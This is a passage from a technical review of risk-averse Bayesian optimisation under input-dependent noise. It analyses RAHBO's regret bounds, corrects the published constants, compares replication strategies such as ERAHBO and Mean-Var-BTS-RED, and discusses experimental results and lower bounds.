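Here γ̂_T is the most information T sample means can give about f if each has noise variance ϱ̄²/k, and Γ_T is the most information T sample variances can give about ρ². The largest variance proxy of the error in a sample variance is η̄², and Makarova and colleagues use 2ϱ̄⁴/(k − 1) for it.

The first term bounds the regret from having to learn the mean, and the second bounds the regret from having to learn the variance. The second term is proportional to α, apart from any effect of α on which points the search chooses, so it disappears for a risk-neutral user. Both terms contain √T. If the mean and variance functions are about equally smooth, not knowing the variance multiplies the bound by a factor that does not depend on T. If the variance function is rougher than the mean, Γ_T grows faster than γ̂_T and the second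 term eventually dominates.

The replication count k appears in several places. With a fixed total of N = Tk evaluations, k√T equals √(kN), so more repeats raise this factor while the logarithms in the denominators reduce it. For a largest noise variance of 9, the combined effect is:

| Repeats k | Factor in the mean term | Factor in the variance term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 18.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 13.6 |
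| 50 | 5.2 | 13.8 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 15.8 |

Going from two repeats to ten lowers the variance factor by a quarter and raises the mean factor by a sixth. Going from 50 to 200 makes both worse, because the search visits fewer points and still makes all the repeats at poor ones. The table leaves out the growth of β, γ̂ and Γ with k, which occurs because less noisy readings carry more information. Che and colleagues prove a similar bound in which k may vary between rounds.

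Both proofs rely on a formula for β that assumes known noise levels, but RAHBO uses estimates and later revises them. The revised estimate for an old reading can depend on that reading, because the reading influenced where the search went next. Both proofs include an argument that the estimates are safely high, but that argument does not address this dependence. A user could avoid the dependence by fixing each reading's noise level at the upper bound available before its round, although early readings would then have too little weight for the rest of the search.

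The variance term also relies on the sub-Gaussian assumption, which sample variances violate under Gaussian noise. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) offers a possible replacement, since it gives confidence widths and regret bounds for versions of GP-UCB under sub-exponential noise.

### Reporting a single point

An engineer who will keep one setting needs a bound on simple regret. To pick that setting, Makarova and colleagues choose the tested point with the highest pessimistic score L, using the score each point had when RAHBO chose it.

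For every tested point, MV(x*) − L(x_t) is at most the width U(x_t) − L(x_t) in that round. The reported point has the smallest value of MV(x*) − L(x_t), so its shortfall is no larger than the average width over the search. This average is at most (a + b)/√T, where

a = 2β√(2γ̂_T / ln(1 + k/ϱ̄²)) and b = 2αβ_var√(2Γ_T / ln(1 + 1/η̄²)).

The inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² then shows that the shortfall is at most ε once

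T ≥ [16β²γ̂_T / ln(1 + k/ϱ̄²) + 16α²β_var²Γ_T / ln(1 + 1/η̄²)] / ε².

Each of these T rounds uses k evaluations. Halving the permitted error takes more than four times as many rounds, because the quantity in square brackets grows with T. If that quantity were constant, the factor would be four. For rough functions, it can be far larger.

In their experiments, Makarova and colleagues instead compare the bounds at the end of the search. Later bounds are usually tighter, but they can be looser because β grows. Keeping the highest lower bound found for each point would use the later data and preserve the proof.

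The simple regret of the reported point cannot be observed directly, but the same bounds limit it. The best score anywhere is at most the highest upper bound U, and the reported point's score is at least its lower bound L, so the regret is at most the highest U minus that L. In the two-candidate example, the highest U was 1.3 and point 1 had an L of 0.4, so the regret from reporting point 1 was at most 0.9. After ten more trials of point 2, the highest U fell to 1.0 and the limit fell to 0.6. The user can calculate this limit without estimating the maximum information gain, and can stop searching once it is small enough.

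Reporting whichever setting produced the best observed value is a poor alternative because the observations are noisy. Suppose a risk-averse search tries option B 50 times and option A only 10 times. The highest result averages about 11.7 for B and 14.6 for A, so this rule usually reports A, although B scores far higher at α = 1.

Makarova and colleagues tried this rule on the simulated laser, with risk weights from 0.5 to 5, and it eliminated RAHBO's advantage over GP-UCB. All the methods ended with similarly noisy settings, because the rule selected noisy settings that had occasionally produced a lucky result. A user who adopts RAHBO to get a single final answer therefore has to change the reporting rule as well as the acquisition rule.

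### Corrections to the published constants

The formulas above differ in several places from those that Makarova and colleagues print, both in the preprint and in the appendix to the conference paper:

| Quantity | As printed | As the derivation gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on β | B + √(γ + 2 ln(1/δ)) | B + √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)) |
| Factor in front of each regret term | 1 | 2 |
| Probability that the regret bound holds | 1 − δ | 1 − 2δ |
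| Factor for the mean in the number of rounds | 4 | 16 |
| Factor for the variance in the number of rounds | 4α | 16α² |

The regret bound is missing a 2 that appears in its proof until the last line. Che and colleagues restore it in their theorem and state the probability as 1 − 2δ. To keep the original probability, a user can build each set of bounds with δ/2 instead of δ. With B = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, this raises β only from 5.0 to 5.2.

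The last correction matters most in practice. The variance part of the width is proportional to α, and solving for the number of rounds squares it. The printed factor omits this squaring, so it is too small whenever α exceeds ¼. At α = 5, the largest value in the laser test, the factor is 20 instead of 400. At α = 100, which Makarova and colleagues use for fraud detection, it is 400 instead of 160,000.

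None of these corrections changes how the bounds grow with T.

### The narrower bounds used in practice

Makarova and colleagues set β to 2, and Che and colleagues set it to 2.5. With B = 1, the formula gives these values only if the trials have provided no information and the user tolerates a chance of failure of 61% for β = 2 or 32% for β = 2.5. Any real search gains some information, so the theorems do not cover either set of experiments.

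The smaller values of β can still work because the theoretical value has to cover even the least favourable function. The experiments therefore test RAHBO's acquisition rule, not its guarantee. Likewise, the stopping limit described above is a reasonable guide with β = 2, but nobody has shown that it then holds with the stated probability.

### Which functions are smooth enough

The kernel determines whether a bound of order β√(Tγ) grows more slowly than T. Since β grows like √γ, the bound is roughly of order γ√T. Let d be the number of settings the user is tuning. A linear kernel describes functions that change in proportion to each setting. The common squared-exponential kernel, used in the temperature example, describes very smooth functions. Matérn kernels have a smoothness parameter ν, and a smaller ν allows rougher functions.

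| Kernel | Growth of γ_T | Growth of the regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | d ln T | d√T ln T |
| Squared-exponential | (ln T)^(d+1) | √T (ln T)^(d+1) |
| Matérn | T^(d/(2ν+d)) | T^(1/2 + d/(2ν+d)) |

The Matérn row leaves out logarithmic factors. Srinivas and colleagues derived the linear rate, and *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) lists the other two. The average regret shrinks towards zero for linear and squared-exponential kernels, but for Matérn kernels only if ν is greater than d/2. RAHBO has two kernels, and both have to meet the condition.

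The original Matérn rate was much worse. *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) restates it as T^(d(d+1)/(2ν+d(d+1))), which requires ν to exceed d(d+1)/2. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, improved it by using the rate at which the kernel's eigenvalues shrink. Each eigenvalue measures how much one independent pattern contributes to the functions that the kernel describes, so if the eigenvalues shrink quickly, a few patterns account for almost everything there is to learn.

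The fraud-detection test, which used a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and three settings, has a guarantee only under the improved rate. Under the original rate, the regret bound grows like T^1.21, which doesn't rule out an increase in average regret. Under the improved rate, it grows like T^0.875, so the average regret must eventually shrink, though slowly.

### Uneven noise and the information gain

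These rates assume that the noise variance is the same everywhere. To apply them to input-dependent noise, Makarova and colleagues show that γ_T is at most its value for constant noise at the largest variance, multiplied by the ratio of the largest to the smallest noise variance. This ratio does not depend on T, so the rates stay the same, but it can be large. For options A and C, it is 9/0.04 = 225. Since the known-variance bound grows roughly in proportion to γ, the guarantee could become 225 times weaker.

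*Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Iwazaki and Takeno, 2025) uses a simpler comparison. Reducing the noise of any trial can only increase the information it gives, so γ_T is at most its value for constant noise at the smallest variance. For the squared-exponential kernel, that value grows like (ln(T/λ²))^(d+1), where λ² is the noise variance. With one setting and T = 1,000, lowering λ² from 9 to 0.04 multiplies this expression by about 4.6. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2 and two settings, the factor is about 4.7. Uneven noise is therefore much less harmful than one might expect from the 225-fold difference in variance.

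RAHBO's unknown-variance bound avoids the ratio in γ̂_T because it assumes the largest noise variance for every sample mean. The ratio can still affect the bound through β, which RAHBO calculates from its estimated noise levels. Where these are lower than the maximum, the same trials carry more information and β is larger. The comparison with the smallest variance also limits this effect.

Iwazaki and Takeno also study a problem in which the noise varies from round to round instead of with the chosen point. The experimenter learns the noise level after each round, and the objective is the mean alone. For squared-exponential kernels, they prove a regret bound of order √V_T, apart from logarithmic factors, where V_T is the sum of the noise variances over all rounds. If that sum stays finite, the regret grows only logarithmically. A similar result for RAHBO would be valuable, because a risk-averse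 search mostly samples points with low noise, but RAHBO's current bound uses the largest noise variance for every round. Iwazaki and Takeno's setting is easier, though, and they leave unknown noise levels to future work.

### Repairs to the analysis

For rough functions, the growth of β can prevent the regret bound from growing more slowly than T. If β stayed constant, the bound would be of order √(Tγ), which grows more slowly than T for every Matérn kernel. Better proofs cannot simply remove the growth of β. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, report a result by Lattimore that confidence bounds of this type cannot, in general, avoid depending on √γ. *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* (2026) constructs a case in which valid intervals must be wide, and gives the required width in terms of the information gain.

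Whitehouse and colleagues improve the guarantee by changing the model instead. They multiply the noise variance in the Gaussian process by a factor λ that grows with the planned length of the search. Each reading then affects the model less, which reduces the information gain, but the part of β that depends on B grows to B√λ. For a Matérn kernel, the best balance between these effects comes from a λ proportional to T^(d/(2ν+2d)), or about 6.6 times a constant for 1,000 rounds with ν = 5/2 and three settings. With this choice, GP-UCB's regret grows like T^((ν+2d)/(2ν+2d)), which is always slower than T.

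RAHBO's theorem fixes λ at 1. The five steps of its proof also work for larger values of λ, so the same repair should apply to each of RAHBO's two models.

Other algorithms reach √(Tγ) by choosing points differently. Phased elimination, which Iwazaki and Takeno build on, divides the search into batches. Within a batch, it always tests the point where the model is most uncertain, regardless of the values measured in that batch. At the end of the batch, it discards every point whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound. Noise in a batch therefore cannot influence which points are tested in it, so β does not need to grow with the information gain. According to *Consequences of Kernel Regularity for Bandit Optimization* (2025), the best-known methods with this guarantee follow an earlier algorithm, SupKernelUCB. Whitehouse and colleagues call it theoretically interesting but computationally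 cumbersome.

For a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the guaranteed regret grows like T raised to these powers:

| Number of settings | GP-UCB, λ = 1 | GP-UCB, growing λ | SupKernelUCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

If both of RAHBO's kernels are of this type, its bound has the powers in the GP-UCB column for λ = 1. Small differences between the powers have a large effect on simple regret. With three settings, halving the guaranteed error takes 256 times as many rounds at λ = 1, about 21 times with a growing λ, and about nine times at the SupKernelUCB rate.

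It also helps to assume that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process instead of a fixed function with a limited norm. Under this assumption, *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) shows that plain GP-UCB has regret of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for squared-exponential and sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels. The proof relies on GP-UCB concentrating its trials in a small region, where they gain much less information than trials chosen to maximise information. The assumption suits the mean better than the variance, since draws from RAHBO's variance model can be negative.

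### What no method can avoid

At α = 0, the problem is ordinary maximisation of an unknown mean, so any limit on what methods can achieve there also applies to a method that must work for every α. *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher, 2017) derives such limits using a set of functions that are nearly flat apart from one narrow peak of height 2ε, which may be at any of M positions. The value at a reported point can be within ε of the maximum for only one of these functions, so a method must find the peak to give a good answer.

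If the noise variance is σ², distinguishing the peak from flat ground takes on the order of σ²/ε² trials near it, and the search has to do this for a large share of the M positions. The limit B on the norm determines how narrow the peak can be, and therefore how large M is. For a Matérn kernel, M grows like (B/ε)^(d/ν), so every method needs at least on the order of

(σ²/ε²)(B/ε)^(d/ν)

rounds to bring its average simple regret down to ε. For the squared-exponential kernel, the second factor is only (ln(B/ε))^(d/2), because narrow peaks are very expensive in its norm.

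The corresponding cumulative regret for a Matérn kernel is at least of order T^((ν+d)/(2ν+d)). The bounds in the SupKernelUCB column match these powers, so no method can improve on them by more than logarithmic factors. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (2026) proves a lower bound of order √(Tγ), up to logarithmic factors, for kernels beyond these two. The regret bounds for plain GP-UCB and RAHBO are therefore larger than the best possible by a factor of about √γ.

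A smaller estimate of γ will not close the gap. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (2026) points out that a lower bound on regret, combined with an upper bound on regret in terms of γ, gives a lower bound on γ. For the squared-exponential kernel, the bound derived this way has the wrong leading power of the logarithm, and the paper obtains the correct rate by a direct construction.

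Logarithmic factors matter more than usual for the squared exponential kernel because their exponent grows with the number of settings, d. According to *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026), the best upper bound on regret still exceeds the general lower bound by a factor of (ln T)^(d/4), which is about 7 for four settings and T = 1,000. The paper nearly closes the gap when the options lie on the surface of a sphere, which suggests that the upper bound is close to the best achievable regret.

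These limits also hold for a risk-averse user. If the noise variance is the same everywhere, every option has the same penalty, so the shortfall in score equals the shortfall in mean. The needle problem is then as hard at α = 5 as at α = 0, provided the assumptions on ρ² allow a constant variance.

Learning the variance adds a difficulty that does depend on α. Suppose an option's variance is either 1 or 0.9. At α = 1, the two cases differ by 0.1 in score, and with Gaussian noise, telling them apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 2,000 trials. At α = 2, a difference of 0.1 in score corresponds to a difference of 0.05 in variance, which takes about 8,200 trials to detect. By comparison, telling a mean of 0 from a mean of 0.1 takes about 1,100 trials when the variance is 1.

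The number of trials grows in proportion to α²/ε², which confirms that α² belongs in the sample-size formula. If the variance has a narrow dip hidden at one of many positions, even more trials should be needed, as happens with the mean. The search would have to find the minimum of ρ² to within ε/α, so the same reasoning suggests that the number of trials grows like (α/ε)^(2+d/ν) for a Matérn variance kernel. With ν = 5/2 and three settings (d = 3), doubling α would then multiply the number of trials by about nine.

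## How many times to repeat each trial

RAHBO repeats every point k times, and the user has to pick k before the search begins. With 200 trials, the search can test 100 different points at k = 2 but only ten at k = 20, which is very few for a search over three or four settings. However, the typical error of each sample variance falls from more than the true variance at k = 2 to about a third of it at k = 20.

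No single k suits every point. Suppose a search at α = 1 has a good estimate of option B, which scores 8.5, and tries a new point with mean 0 and variance 1. After two trials, the sample mean has a standard deviation of 0.71, so the new point's mean is about 12 standard deviations below B's score, and the variance penalty can only lower the point's score further. With k = 20, the other 18 trials would not change the conclusion that B is better. If the new point scored 8.4 instead, 20 trials would be far too few to distinguish it from B.

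Wasted repeats also increase cumulative regret. At α = 1, each trial of option A adds 7.5, so a visit to A adds 15 with two repeats and 150 with 20.

### More repeats where there is more noise

Dai and colleagues consider experiments in which many trials run side by side, such as plants growing in the same laboratory. Each round has a budget of 𝔹 trials, which the experimenter divides between new points and repeats. Their method for the mean-variance score is Mean-Var-BTS-RED, where BTS-RED stands for batch Thompson sampling for replicable experimental design. It fills a round as follows:

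1. Draw one random function from the Gaussian process for the mean and another from the Gaussian process for the negative variance.
2. Add the two functions with weights ω and 1 − ω, and pick the point where the sum is largest.
3. Find U, the upper confidence bound on the noise variance at that point, and assign the point n = ⌈U/R²⌉ repeats. (The brackets mean rounding up.)
4. Go back to step 1 until the round's budget runs out.
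5. Run all the trials together, then add each point's sample mean and sample variance to the two models.

The random draws replace RAHBO's optimism. Where a model is uncertain, its draws vary widely, so an uncertain point sometimes has the best drawn value. Successive draws also tend to give different points, which makes it easy to fill a round, whereas RAHBO's rule would return the same point until new results arrived.

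R² is the largest noise variance the user will accept in a sample mean. Suppose 𝔹 = 50, the largest variance is 9 and R² is 1.48, the value Dai and colleagues recommend in this case based on their theory. If the variances are already known, option A gets seven repeats. Options B and C need only one each, but they get two because the method can't compute a sample variance from fewer. The sample means then have variances of 1.29, 0.5 and 0.02, all below the limit. Early in a search, U is high almost everywhere, so even low-noise points get many repeats until the variance model improves.

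If the last point in a round needs 12 repeats and only seven trials remain, the experimenter runs seven and carries the other five over to the next round.

This allocation works better for estimating the mean than the variance. With n proportional to the noise variance, every sample mean has about the same error, but the error in a sample variance is still three times as large at A as at B. To equalise those errors, A would need about 81 times as many repeats as B. The rule also spends the most trials on the noisiest points, which a risk-averse user is least likely to want. It avoids this only indirectly, because the random draws seldom pick such points once the variance model is accurate.

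### The recommended precision

A small R² gives accurate readings of a few points, and a large one gives rough readings of many. Dai and colleagues choose between these by minimising a regret bound for the version of their method that optimises the mean alone. The part of the bound that depends on R² is the square root of

R² / (𝔹/(σ²max/R² + 1) − 1),

where σ²max is the largest noise variance. The numerator falls as readings become more accurate, while the denominator falls as rounds hold fewer points. Setting the derivative to zero gives

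R² = σ²max(√𝔹 + 1)/(𝔹 − 1).

The formula simplifies to σ²max/(√𝔹 − 1), which is a third of the largest variance for 𝔹 = 16 and a ninth for 𝔹 = 100. A point with the largest variance therefore gets √𝔹 − 1 repeats. A round of 16 trials has room for five such points with three repeats each, and a round of 100 has room for eleven with nine each.

In their experiments, Dai and colleagues multiply the recommended R² by a factor κ of 0.2 or 0.3, because the bound may be loose. With 𝔹 = 50, this gives the noisiest points 31 or 21 repeats instead of seven. The largest variance is usually unknown, so they replace it with the largest sample variance seen so far, which makes R² depend on one of the least reliable numbers in the data.

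For the mean-variance score, with squared-exponential kernels and finitely many options, they prove a regret bound of order

√(T/b) · [ωRΓ + (1 − ω)R′Γ′], with b = 𝔹/⌈σ²max/R²⌉ − 1,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here b is a lower limit on the number of points in a round. Γ and Γ′ are the maximum information gains about the mean and the variance from T𝔹 readings, and R′ is the bound on the error in a sample variance that they derive from the chi-squared distribution. The second term does not shrink when R does, because R′ depends on the minimum number of repeats and not on the number actually used. Minimising this bound would therefore recommend fewer repeats than the mean-only formula, which Dai and colleagues keep for simplicity.

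The proof assumes that no point gets more than ⌈σ²max/R²⌉ repeats. But the number of repeats, n, depends on U, which can exceed the largest variance while the model is uncertain, so n can exceed this maximum. Capping U at a known upper limit, as RAHBO does, would fix this.

Regret also has a narrower meaning here than in RAHBO's theorem, because it counts only the best point in each round. At α = 1, a round that tests A, B and C has zero regret, although every trial of A loses 7.5. This measure suits an engineer looking for one good setting, but not the operators of a laser. Dai and colleagues say their analysis can be adapted to count every point.

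They also argue that their bound is never worse than the bound for repeating every point n₀ times. They compare a factor of about σmax/√𝔹 in their own bound with σmax/√n₀ for the uniform method. But a uniform method can test 𝔹/n₀ points at once in each round. Counting all of these points, as their own formula for constant noise does, gives the uniform method a factor of σmax/√𝔹 for every n₀. The two bounds are then about equal, as expected when both assume the largest variance everywhere, so the case for adapting the number of repeats has to come from experiments.

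### Tests with 50 trials per round

In most of their tests, Dai and colleagues used 𝔹 = 50 and compared their methods with Thompson sampling that repeated every point the same number of times. In the first test, on artificial functions of one input, the goal was the highest mean. Five repeats per point led to fast progress at first but poor results later, because the estimates were inaccurate. Twenty repeats led to slower progress but a better final result, and a single trial per point did much worse than either. The adaptive method did better than every fixed number of repeats, as did its mean-variance version in a second artificial test.

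The plant test used models fitted to data from plants grown under 56 combinations of acidity and ammonium concentration, with six repeats of each. One goal was a large leaf area. The other was a large value of 0.8 times the leaf area minus 0.2 times the area of tipburn, a browning of the leaf edges. Mean-Var-BTS-RED did better on both goals than the methods that used a fixed number of repeats.

In the third test, Dai and colleagues tuned two settings of a program that classifies handwritten characters. They ran it at each of 6,400 combinations on the handwriting of 100 people, and treated the variation between people as noise. Their method was again competitive, and remained so with 30 or 100 trials per round. They also report good results on two control problems with 12 and 14 settings.

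RAHBO did worse than Mean-Var-BTS-RED in all three mean-variance tests, and so badly on the handwriting task that Dai and colleagues left it off the graph. It was at a severe disadvantage because it picks one point at a time, so to use 50 parallel trials it had to repeat that point 50 times. A method that repeats each point five times could test ten points in the same round. The disadvantage was greatest on the handwriting task, where the noise was small and a few repeats would have been enough.

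This comparison is fair if time is the limit, as when each round takes a whole growing season, because a method that cannot use parallel trials well is then at a real disadvantage. It is less fair if the total number of trials is the limit, because RAHBO could have tested ten points five times each with the trials used in one round. The comparison with fixed-repeat Thompson sampling is better evidence about adaptive replication, because both methods work in batches.

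### Stopping when a point has lost

Che and colleagues base the number of repeats on how promising a point looks. Their method, ERAHBO (efficient and risk-averse heteroscedastic Bayesian optimisation), keeps RAHBO's two models and picks each point by the same optimistic score. At the start of each round, it records the best pessimistic score among the points tested so far. The experimenter runs the new point twice, then adds one trial at a time and updates both models. The repeats stop once the point's optimistic score is no higher than the recorded pessimistic score, or the count reaches a limit, which Che and colleagues set at 20.

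If the best plausible value of a new point is below the worst plausible value of an old one, more trials of the new point will not make it the best choice.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The best pessimistic score so far is 0.5, α is 1, and four new points each have a noise variance of 0.25. The bounds are one standard deviation wide for both the mean and the variance. Ignoring help from neighbouring points, the optimistic score is then above the estimate by 0.71 after two trials, 0.29 after nine and 0.19 after 20. If the estimates stay constant as trials accumulate, the rule gives:

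| Estimated score | Shortfall from 0.5 | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 20 (limit) |
| 0.7 | none | 20 (limit) |

The four points take 51 trials instead of the 80 that RAHBO would use at k = 20. Without the limit, the third point would need 74 trials. Che and colleagues show that the number of trials needed grows like one over the square of the shortfall, so the limit matters most for points that are nearly as good as the best.

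The rule saves trials only on points that look worse than one already tested. The fourth point is probably better than anything tested before, but it still gets all 20 repeats, which helps if the user will eventually report it and wants a reliable estimate. The rule also needs a good point to compare against. If all the pessimistic scores so far are low, even a mediocre new point stays above them and gets all 20 repeats.

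In their experiments, Che and colleagues use bounds of 2.5 standard deviations to choose points, but bounds of only one standard deviation to decide when to stop repeating them. The narrower bounds make the rule drop points quickly, so it will sometimes drop a good one after an unlucky start. The search may return to that point later, because it uses the wider bounds to choose points.

### Nineteen tuning tasks

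Che and colleagues tested ERAHBO on the recorded training runs they used to compare RAHBO with GP-UCB. The recordings cover 19 tasks, with 50 runs for each of 512 configurations per task. Each task pairs one of three learning programs with a problem such as balancing a pole, controlling a simulated robot or navigating a small grid world. The result of a run is the program's average reward over 128 evaluation episodes after training. The team repeated every search 20 times, with five new starting points each time.

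The tests excluded configurations that failed to return a number, which removed 182 of the 512 for one simulated robot. Someone who wants reliable training would probably count such a failure as the worst kind of risk, so the tests omit part of what a risk-averse user cares about.

ERAHBO had an average rank of 1.79 by final simple regret, ahead of RAHBO (2.37 with k = 2 and 2.42 with k = 20) and GP-UCB (3.42). It beat both versions of RAHBO on seven tasks and at least one version on 16. In a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares methods task by task, ERAHBO was significantly better than GP-UCB and RAHBO with k = 20, but Che and colleagues report no significant advantage over RAHBO with k = 2. GP-UCB also had to use 20 repeats per point, so some of its deficit may come from the repeats rather than from ignoring risk.

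They also counted the evaluations each method needed to bring regret down to a given share of its starting level. The averages cover only tasks on which all four methods got there, with standard errors after the ± sign:

| Regret remaining | Tasks | ERAHBO | RAHBO, k = 20 | RAHBO, k = 2 | GP-UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15 | 41 ± 6 | 62 ± 9 | 81 ± 43 | 84 ± 25 |
| 50% | 12 | 108 ± 15 | 133 ± 16 | 139 ± 92 | 198 ± 53 |
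| 25% | 11 | 194 ± 33 | 305 ± 42 | 148 ± 72 | 359 ± 99 |

The averages for RAHBO with k = 2 are misleading. It needed 1,185 evaluations to halve the regret on one task but averaged 44 on the other 11, where ERAHBO averaged 105. It halved the regret sooner than ERAHBO on 10 of the 12 tasks. It was often the best of the four methods, but it sometimes gets stuck and was also often the worst.

Che and colleagues compared ERAHBO with RAHBO at five fixed values of k between 2 and 20. ERAHBO ranked ahead of all five only after about 750 evaluations, which is more than is practical in many experiments. ERAHBO is therefore the safer choice when the user does not know which k will suit the task, but RAHBO with k = 2 is usually faster when the budget is small.

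The weakest results came from XLand, the group of grid-world problems. Few configurations there perform well, so the search has no good point to compare others against and uses its trials on repeats. In one XLand task, RAHBO with k = 2 cut the regret to a quarter of its starting level in 45 evaluations. ERAHBO needed 1,238 evaluations to cut it to three quarters and never got it down to half.

Che and colleagues partly remedied this by starting with very narrow stopping bounds and widening them during the search. One schedule brought ERAHBO close to RAHBO with k = 2 on XLand. It keeps the width below 0.01 standard deviations for the first 90% of the search. For most of its length, the search therefore works much like k = 2, comparing plain estimates and trying a point more than twice only if it looks like the best so far. They compared the schedules on the same tasks, so the gain may be smaller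 on new ones.

### The bias from stopping early

Che and colleagues prove that ERAHBO's regret, counted once per trial, is at most of order

k_max√(Tγ) + αk_max√(TΓ),

apart from logarithmic factors and the growth of the confidence widths. Here k_max is the limit on repeats, and γ and Γ are the information gains for the mean and the variance. This has the same form as the bound for RAHBO with k = k_max, so it gives no credit for the trials that early stopping saves. It also assumes that the results in each round behave like ordinary sample means and variances, which holds if the experimenter fixes the number of repeats before seeing them. ERAHBO decides while looking at the results. Che and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave a full analysis of it to others.

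Using early results to decide whether to continue testing can bias the sample mean. In a simplified example, someone tests option B, whose true mean is 9.5 and variance 1, twice. They stop if the average is below 9.5 and otherwise continue to 20 trials. Half the time they stop, with an average result of 8.94. The other half of the time they continue, and the average is 9.56 because the 18 further trials dilute the high early results. The expected sample mean is therefore 9.25 instead of 9.5.

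The variance estimate has the opposite bias. Suppose the person stops after two trials if the sample variance is above 1 and otherwise continues to 20. The expected sample variance is then 1.46, although the true variance is 1. Both biases make a point look worse than it is, and they are strongest at points whose first trials went badly.

Weighting each reading correctly in the model removes much of the damage. In the first example, weighting the two averages by their numbers of trials, 2 and 20, gives exactly 9.5. ERAHBO's model of the mean does something similar by dividing the noise variance of each reading by the number of repeats. When the noise variances are known, the confidence bounds that RAHBO takes from Kirschner and Krause hold simultaneously after every trial, so they remain valid whatever made the experimenter stop.

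The weak point is the model of the variance. In their experiments, Che and colleagues give every sample variance the same noise level, so a sample variance from two trials counts as much as one from 20, and the upward bias does not cancel. Weighting each sample variance by k − 1 would remove the bias in the second example, but it would not complete the proof, because the estimated variances also set the weights in the model of the mean.

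Mean-Var-BTS-RED avoids the problem by using earlier rounds to set n before the new trials run. This means it cannot change n if the first two results are terrible.

### Other rules for the number of repeats

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Design of Expected Improvement for Continuous Simulation Optimization*, return to a fixed number of repeats and ask how large it should be. They search for the best mean under Gaussian noise of unknown, input-dependent variance. Their method sets the weight of each point's reading from that point's own sample variance, subject to a small minimum value, whereas RAHBO pools the sample variances in a second model. If a sample variance happens to be far too low, the model gives a poor reading too much weight, so the confidence bounds have to be wider to allow for the worst case.

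Their correction multiplies the noise part of the confidence width by a factor that depends on k. For 1,000 trials in total and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives:

| Repeats k | Points tested | Widening factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 13 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 50 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.5 |

With two repeats at each of 500 points, some sample variance will probably be almost zero, which makes the guarantee useless. Beyond 20 repeats the factor hardly improves, while the number of points keeps falling. Wang and colleagues prove that the best k for their bound grows in proportion to ln(T/δ), where T is now the total number of trials and δ the tolerated chance of failure. At δ = 0.05, increasing the budget from 1,000 to 1,000,000 trials therefore requires only about 70% more repeats per point. Learning the variances this way increases the regret bound by at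 most a logarithmic factor.

The result does not apply directly to the mean-variance score. Wang and colleagues use the sample variances only to weight the readings, where an error of 30% is harmless. In the mean-variance score the variance is part of the objective, so at a high risk weight the same error could change which option scores best. RAHBO's pooling reduces this error without extra repeats, provided the variance is smooth. Unlike RAHBO's guarantee, however, Wang and colleagues' guarantee properly covers Gaussian noise.

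In *Adaptive Replication Strategies in Trust-Region-Based Bayesian Optimization of Stochastic Functions*, the user picks a target reduction in the model's variance at the chosen point, for example 20%, and the method uses the fewest repeats that achieve it. If the model's variance is σ² and the noise variance is ρ², a 20% cut takes ρ²/(4σ²) repeats, rounded up. With noise of variance 9, that is three repeats when σ = 1 and 57 when σ = 0.2. The number therefore rises as the search closes in on a good region and the model's variance there shrinks. In Dai and colleagues' rule, the number depends on the upper bound on the noise, not on the model's uncertainty about the mean. At a given point it tends to fall as the search continues, because the variance model becomes more certain and the bound tightens.

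The same work separates the cost of setting up a trial from the cost of repeating it. On a quantum computer, preparing a circuit can cost 100 to 1,000 times as much as taking one measurement from it. A second version of the method divides a plan's expected benefit by its total cost. In one example with a limit of ten repeats, it chose two repeats when each cost as much as the set-up, six when each cost a tenth as much, and ten when each cost a thousandth as much. The method optimises only the mean and has no formal convergence proof. RAHBO's k does not depend on these costs, so its users have to account for them when choosing k.

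Other researchers let the search choose between a repeat and a new point one trial at a time. *Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models* (2026) does this by looking a few trials ahead. With a horizon of three, it compares four plans, each of which tests one new point at a different stage and otherwise makes repeats. If the plan that leaves the least uncertainty starts with the new point, the search tests a new point next. Otherwise it repeats an old one. A longer horizon favours repeats, so the user can change the balance by adjusting the horizon. The method is designed to produce an accurate model rather than to find a high score. For a mean-variance search, the rule would also have to value what a repeat reveals about the noise at the points most likely to be best.

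## Risk-averse bandits and their different notion of regret

At α = 1.5625, options B and C have the same mean-variance score, about 7.94. RAHBO's definition of regret adds up the shortfall in score of each chosen point, so a learner who alternates between B and C has no regret. But the learner's results move between about 9.5 and about 8, and the variance of the whole sequence is 1.08, more than that of either option alone. Sani and colleagues judge a learner by the mean and variance of the whole sequence, so alternating adds regret under their definition.

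They study a bandit problem, in which a learner has K options, called arms. In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one arm and receives a random reward, which their theory assumes lies between 0 and 1. A reward from one arm gives no information about the others.

### Splitting the regret

Let wᵢ be the share of rounds the learner spends on arm i, let mᵢ and sᵢ² be the mean and variance of the rewards from that arm, and let m be the mean of all the rewards. A reward differs from m partly because it differs from its own arm's mean and partly because that arm's mean differs from m. Squaring the total difference and averaging over the run gives

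variance of the sequence = Σ wᵢsᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)².

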